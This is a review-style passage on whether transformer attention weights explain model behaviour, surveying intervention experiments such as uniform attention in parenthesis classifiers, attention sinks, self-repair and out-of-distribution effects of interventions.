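Li and colleagues trained 270 transformers, with one to three layers and two or four heads per layer, to classify strings of parentheses. A model could reach perfect accuracy on the training data with either of two rules. Under the counting rule, a string is valid if it has as many opening as closing parentheses. Under the nesting rule, each closing parenthesis must also come after its partner. Every training string satisfied both rules or neither. They then tested the models on 1,000 strings where the rules disagree, such as "())(", and scored an answer as correct if it followed the nesting rule.

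Setting equal attention weights in all heads at once lowered accuracy on the familiar kind of string by only 0.6% on average. On the strings where the rules disagree, accuracy changed substantially, in a direction that depended on the model's heads. Models got worse if they had heads that consistently attended to positions by which the string had more closing than opening parentheses. Models got better at following the nesting rule if they had heads that attended to such positions only when the whole string also had more closing than opening parentheses, and otherwise attended to the remaining positions.

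The small loss on familiar strings is less surprising given a proof, cited by Li and colleagues, that equal attention is enough for balancing parentheses. If each opening parenthesis has a value of +1 and each closing one −1, equal attention over the string so far gives the running total divided by the number of parentheses. For "())(", this gives 1, 0, −1/3 and 0. The final zero means that the counts match, which is all that is needed to classify the familiar strings. The MLP can flag the negative number, and a second layer with equal weights can average the flags to detect that the nesting is wrong. However, a model trained with free attention may not have learned this solution, and the results on the unfamiliar strings suggest that many had not learned it fully.

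The second set of strings is the control that the 2019 tests lacked. Anyone who had tested only familiar strings would have concluded that the attention patterns were irrelevant. Across models, the effect of equal weights on one kind of string correlated only weakly (0.24) with the effect on the other. Li and colleagues also altered heads one at a time and replaced attention with its average instead of equal weights, and the two kinds of head still had opposite effects.

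Their other result suggests that a heatmap can be useful even if it fails an intervention test. Models with either kind of head, identified from familiar strings alone, were more likely to follow the nesting rule on unfamiliar ones. The second kind therefore helped predict whether a model would follow the rule, even though it made the model worse at doing so. Someone could use it to forecast the model's behaviour, but would be wrong to take it for the cause.

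### Shifting attention towards function words

In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) altered attention in four language models with 124 million to 3.2 billion parameters to find out whether articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model retain context because it attends to them. They added a constant δ to the attention score of each such token before the softmax, in every layer and head. Like Jain and Wallace, they changed the attention weights of a trained model and looked for an effect, but they chose the direction of the change to test a hypothesis.

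As an added control, they checked that attention had moved. Shuffling necessarily moves the weights, but in a transformer the altered vectors also change the scores in later layers, which could undo some of the shift. With δ = 2, average attention to function words five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B (16%) and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in LLaMA-3.2-1B (24%).

These increases are small for such a large δ, since adding 2 to a score multiplies the token's weight by about 7.4 relative to tokens without the bonus. They may be small because the figures pool function words with other tokens, as 0.0113 is also the average Dangal and Shakya report for all tokens at that distance in OPT-1.3B. If the figures are right as described, the intervention was mild compared with those of 2019. If function words held half the attention, a 20% increase would move a tenth of the total, while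 the trained adversary on IMDb with λ = 0.001 moved at least 89%.

GPT-2 and LLaMA-3.2-1B showed no significant improvement at any distance. OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 percentage points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got worse by 0.3 points at 40 to 90, so the net effect was about zero. LLaMA-3.2-3B got worse by up to 5.0 points, but this result comes from only two random seeds. Dangal and Shakya conclude that average attention describes but does not determine what a model does, and that function words contribute through what their hidden states compute.

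The evidence for this is weaker than it looks. They verified the shift only at a distance of five tokens, and acknowledge that the bias could have had less effect at the longer distances where they found nothing. It is also unclear whether they measured the model's behaviour. They report these results as changes in "degradation", the percentage by which attention falls between five tokens back and some greater distance. If they used that measure here, they found that one attention statistic barely changed when they altered attention, and whether the model's predictions changed remains unknown.

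### Moving attention within an image

The intervention most similar to shuffling was done on models that answer questions about images. Some of these models first generate a few vectors that do not stand for any word, which improves their answers. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Visual Memory*, found that several such models attend to a narrower part of the image while generating these vectors than while answering, and then tested whether this narrower attention helps.

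The experiment used questions that a model answered correctly with the extra vectors and wrongly without them. It removed the vectors and changed only how the answer's attention was distributed over the image, in the layers where the narrowing had been greatest. The total attention on the image stayed fixed. The first condition used the distribution from when the model had been generating its extra vectors. The second used an equally concentrated distribution over random places. The third, called the oracle, put the attention on the part of the image that the question was about. The table gives the share of questions that became correct.

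| Model | Questions | Transplanted | Random | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH-SFT | 45 | 47% | 42% | 60% |
| MVH-RL | 18 | 39% | 33% | 56% |
| ILVR-Stage1 | 78 | 36% | 33% | 49% |

Shuffling also changes where attention falls without changing how concentrated it is, but here the output changed. The model's own distribution did only 3 to 6 points better than the random one, and each 95% interval for the difference includes zero. Because there were so few questions, Guo and colleagues rightly decline to call the two equivalent.

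The selection of questions makes it uncertain whether concentrated attention helps wherever it falls. The model had answered all of them wrongly before the intervention, so changing an answer could not lower its score. Guo and colleagues put chance at 25% on these multiple-choice benchmarks, but with four options, a model that dropped its wrong answer and picked one of the other three at random would be right a third of the time. The random condition recovered 33% to 42%, so part of its success may come from disturbing the model rather than focusing it. Applying the same changes to questions the model had answered correctly would help settle this by showing how many right answers the disturbance destroys.

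The oracle did 16 to 23 points better than random attention, which suggests that location does matter when the attention reaches the right part of the image. Similarly, *DyCo-RL* (2026) found in a visual-reasoning experiment that targeted interventions on attention usually corrected more wrong responses than interventions at random locations.

### Taking weight away from a sink

In many transformers, a single token attracts a disproportionate share of attention from many positions. Such a token is called an attention sink, and it would dominate any heatmap. Fesser and colleagues tested what sinks do by removing their weight and rescaling the rest to sum to one, as Serrano and Smith had done in text classifiers:

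Ã_ij = A_ij / (1 − A_is) for every j other than the sink s

As a control, they also changed the sink's value while leaving the attention weights alone. This separates the effect of where a head attends from the effect of the value at that position.

In the first experiment, a transformer block with one head had to leave some tokens unchanged and turn the others into zeros. Attention must add nothing to a token that stays unchanged, but softmax weights always sum to one, so the head cannot attend to nothing. Instead, the trained block directed 99.29% of the unchanged tokens' attention to one dedicated token, whose value was about 125 times smaller than an ordinary token's. The tokens to be zeroed gave it 1.22% of their attention. The table shows the block's mean squared error and the size of the change in its output after each intervention.

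| Intervention | Error | Output change, tokens to leave unchanged | Output change, tokens to turn into zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.019 | 0 | 0 |
| Set the sink's value to zero | 0.019 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| Give the sink an ordinary value | 0.500 | 0.979 | 0.081 |
| Remove attention from the sink | 0.144 | 0.500 | 0.081 |

Removing the sink's weight raised the error more than sevenfold, although the sink contained almost nothing, because the remaining weights were rescaled. When a sink holds 99.29% of the attention, the formula multiplies every other weight by about 141, so the head adds information that it had been keeping out. The sink's weight mattered because it switched the head off. A reader who took the heatmap to mean that the output depended on the sink's content would be wrong, but the increase in error would seem to support that reading.

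The same contrast appeared in pretrained vision transformers. For one group of sinks, setting the value to zero hardly changed the final image representations, while removing the attention changed them much more. For another group, both interventions had large effects because these sinks add a shared vector to many positions.

A second experiment shows why similar heatmaps can mean different things in different layers. A two-layer transformer had to find one token in a sequence and add a transformed copy of it to every position. Both layers learned to attend to that token, which received 93% of the attention in the first layer and 97% in the second. Fesser and colleagues then replaced the token's value with the corresponding value from another sequence. In the second layer, this shifted the output towards the other sequence's content, with a cosine similarity of 0.94 to the expected change.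 In the first layer, it had only a small effect. Yet removing attention to the token in the first layer raised the error from 0.048 to 0.589, so that attention was useful for something other than supplying the content that reached the output.

### When other components make up for the change

In the 2019 classifier, a prediction could stay the same under new attention weights only if the hidden states that received those weights supported it. In a transformer, the prediction can also stay the same because later components respond to the change.

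McGrath and colleagues called this the Hydra effect. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), they disabled an attention layer in a language model while it recalled facts, and another attention layer increased its own effect on the answer. Rushing and Nanda measured such self-repair for individual heads of the language model Pythia-1B in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024). They split the change in the score of the correct next token into two parts:

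change in score = change in the head's direct contribution + self-repair

Suppose a head adds 2.0 to the score, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.5. Self-repair is then 1.5. An experimenter who looked only at the output would conclude that the head contributed a quarter of what it did. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair for many heads in later layers, but it was imperfect, so removing a head usually left a small but noticeable loss.

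Some of the repaired heads were in the last layer, where no attention or MLP layer follows that could compensate for their removal. Rushing and Nanda attributed part of the effect to the final normalisation, which divides the whole vector by a measure of its size. If removing a head makes the vector smaller, the division enlarges the rest of the vector.

Self-repair can occur without a spare component taking over. Suppose one head adds 3 to the score of a name and a second head responds by subtracting 2. Removing the first head also stops the second from subtracting, so the score falls by 1 instead of 3. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much apparent self-repair is opposition of this kind, already present in the intact model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both processes in the language model Pythia-410M. As the experimenters removed ten heads that retrieve information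 from the text, one at a time, backup heads contributed more and the heads that suppress copying became almost inactive.

An unchanged output is poor evidence that the altered attention did nothing. Li and colleagues reach this conclusion about their own experiment and suggest that backup circuits protect the models on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones. This explanation is limited because they made attention uniform in every head at once, so no head could compensate with a learned attention pattern. Any backup had to work with equal weights or through the MLPs.

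An experimenter can test for compensation by preventing it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) removes a set of heads, then repeats the removal while freezing a suspected backup head. The difference in performance between the two runs is that head's share of the compensation. The same method could be applied to attention weights by altering one head's weights and freezing the later layers, which would nearly reproduce the conditions of Jain and Wallace's experiment.

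A bypass can also hide the effect of attention even when no other component adapts to the change. *When and why do handcrafted cues help self-supervised anti-spoofing?* (Won, 2026) studied a fake-speech detector that attends over thirteen layers of a pretrained speech transformer but also passes their unweighted average straight to the classifier. Won removed one layer at a time from the attention path only. For replayed recordings, removing a layer tended to do more harm the more attention it received, with a correlation of 0.62. For synthetic speech the correlation was −0.28, which could easily be due to chance with only thirteen layers. Removing the whole attention branch made the detector worse on replayed recordings and slightly better on synthetic speech. The attention weights were therefore informative only where the detector needed attention, which agrees with Wiegreffe and Pinter's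 reason for discarding tasks that equal weights can solve.

### Weights that no trained transformer computed

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies literally to most of these interventions, since the models' attention layers did not compute the altered weights. Their complaint about a separate search for every text does not apply, because equal weights and a fixed bonus for function words are single rules used on every input.

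The worry about detaching weights from the model they were trained with is more serious for transformers than for the BiLSTM, whose output could not leave the range of the word-level scores. In a transformer, the vector produced by the altered weights passes through further attention layers and MLPs, which may produce unpredictable outputs when given a vector unlike any they received in training. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network's internal vectors outside their natural range. This can activate pathways that the network does not normally use, and the result may seem to confirm a mechanism that plays no part in the network's ordinary behaviour.

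Researchers can test this version of the objection by measuring how far the altered vectors lie from natural ones and choosing interventions that keep the distance small. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) lists several ways to keep it small, including replacing a vector with one the network computed for another input, and also tries to separate harmful departures from harmless ones. By this standard, the value swaps between sequences in Fesser and colleagues' experiments are safer than removing a sink's weight and multiplying the others by 141. Guo and colleagues' transplanted attention is safer than their random attention because the model produced it, although at a different point in its response.

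Retraining avoids unfamiliar vectors but tests a different question, as it did in 2019. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar contrast in zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupts the bird's song, but the song recovers after permanent damage to the same region. The sudden intervention disturbs other circuits that relied on normal input, while the recovery shows that the bird can sing without the region. Neither result alone establishes what the region contributed to the song before it was silenced or damaged.
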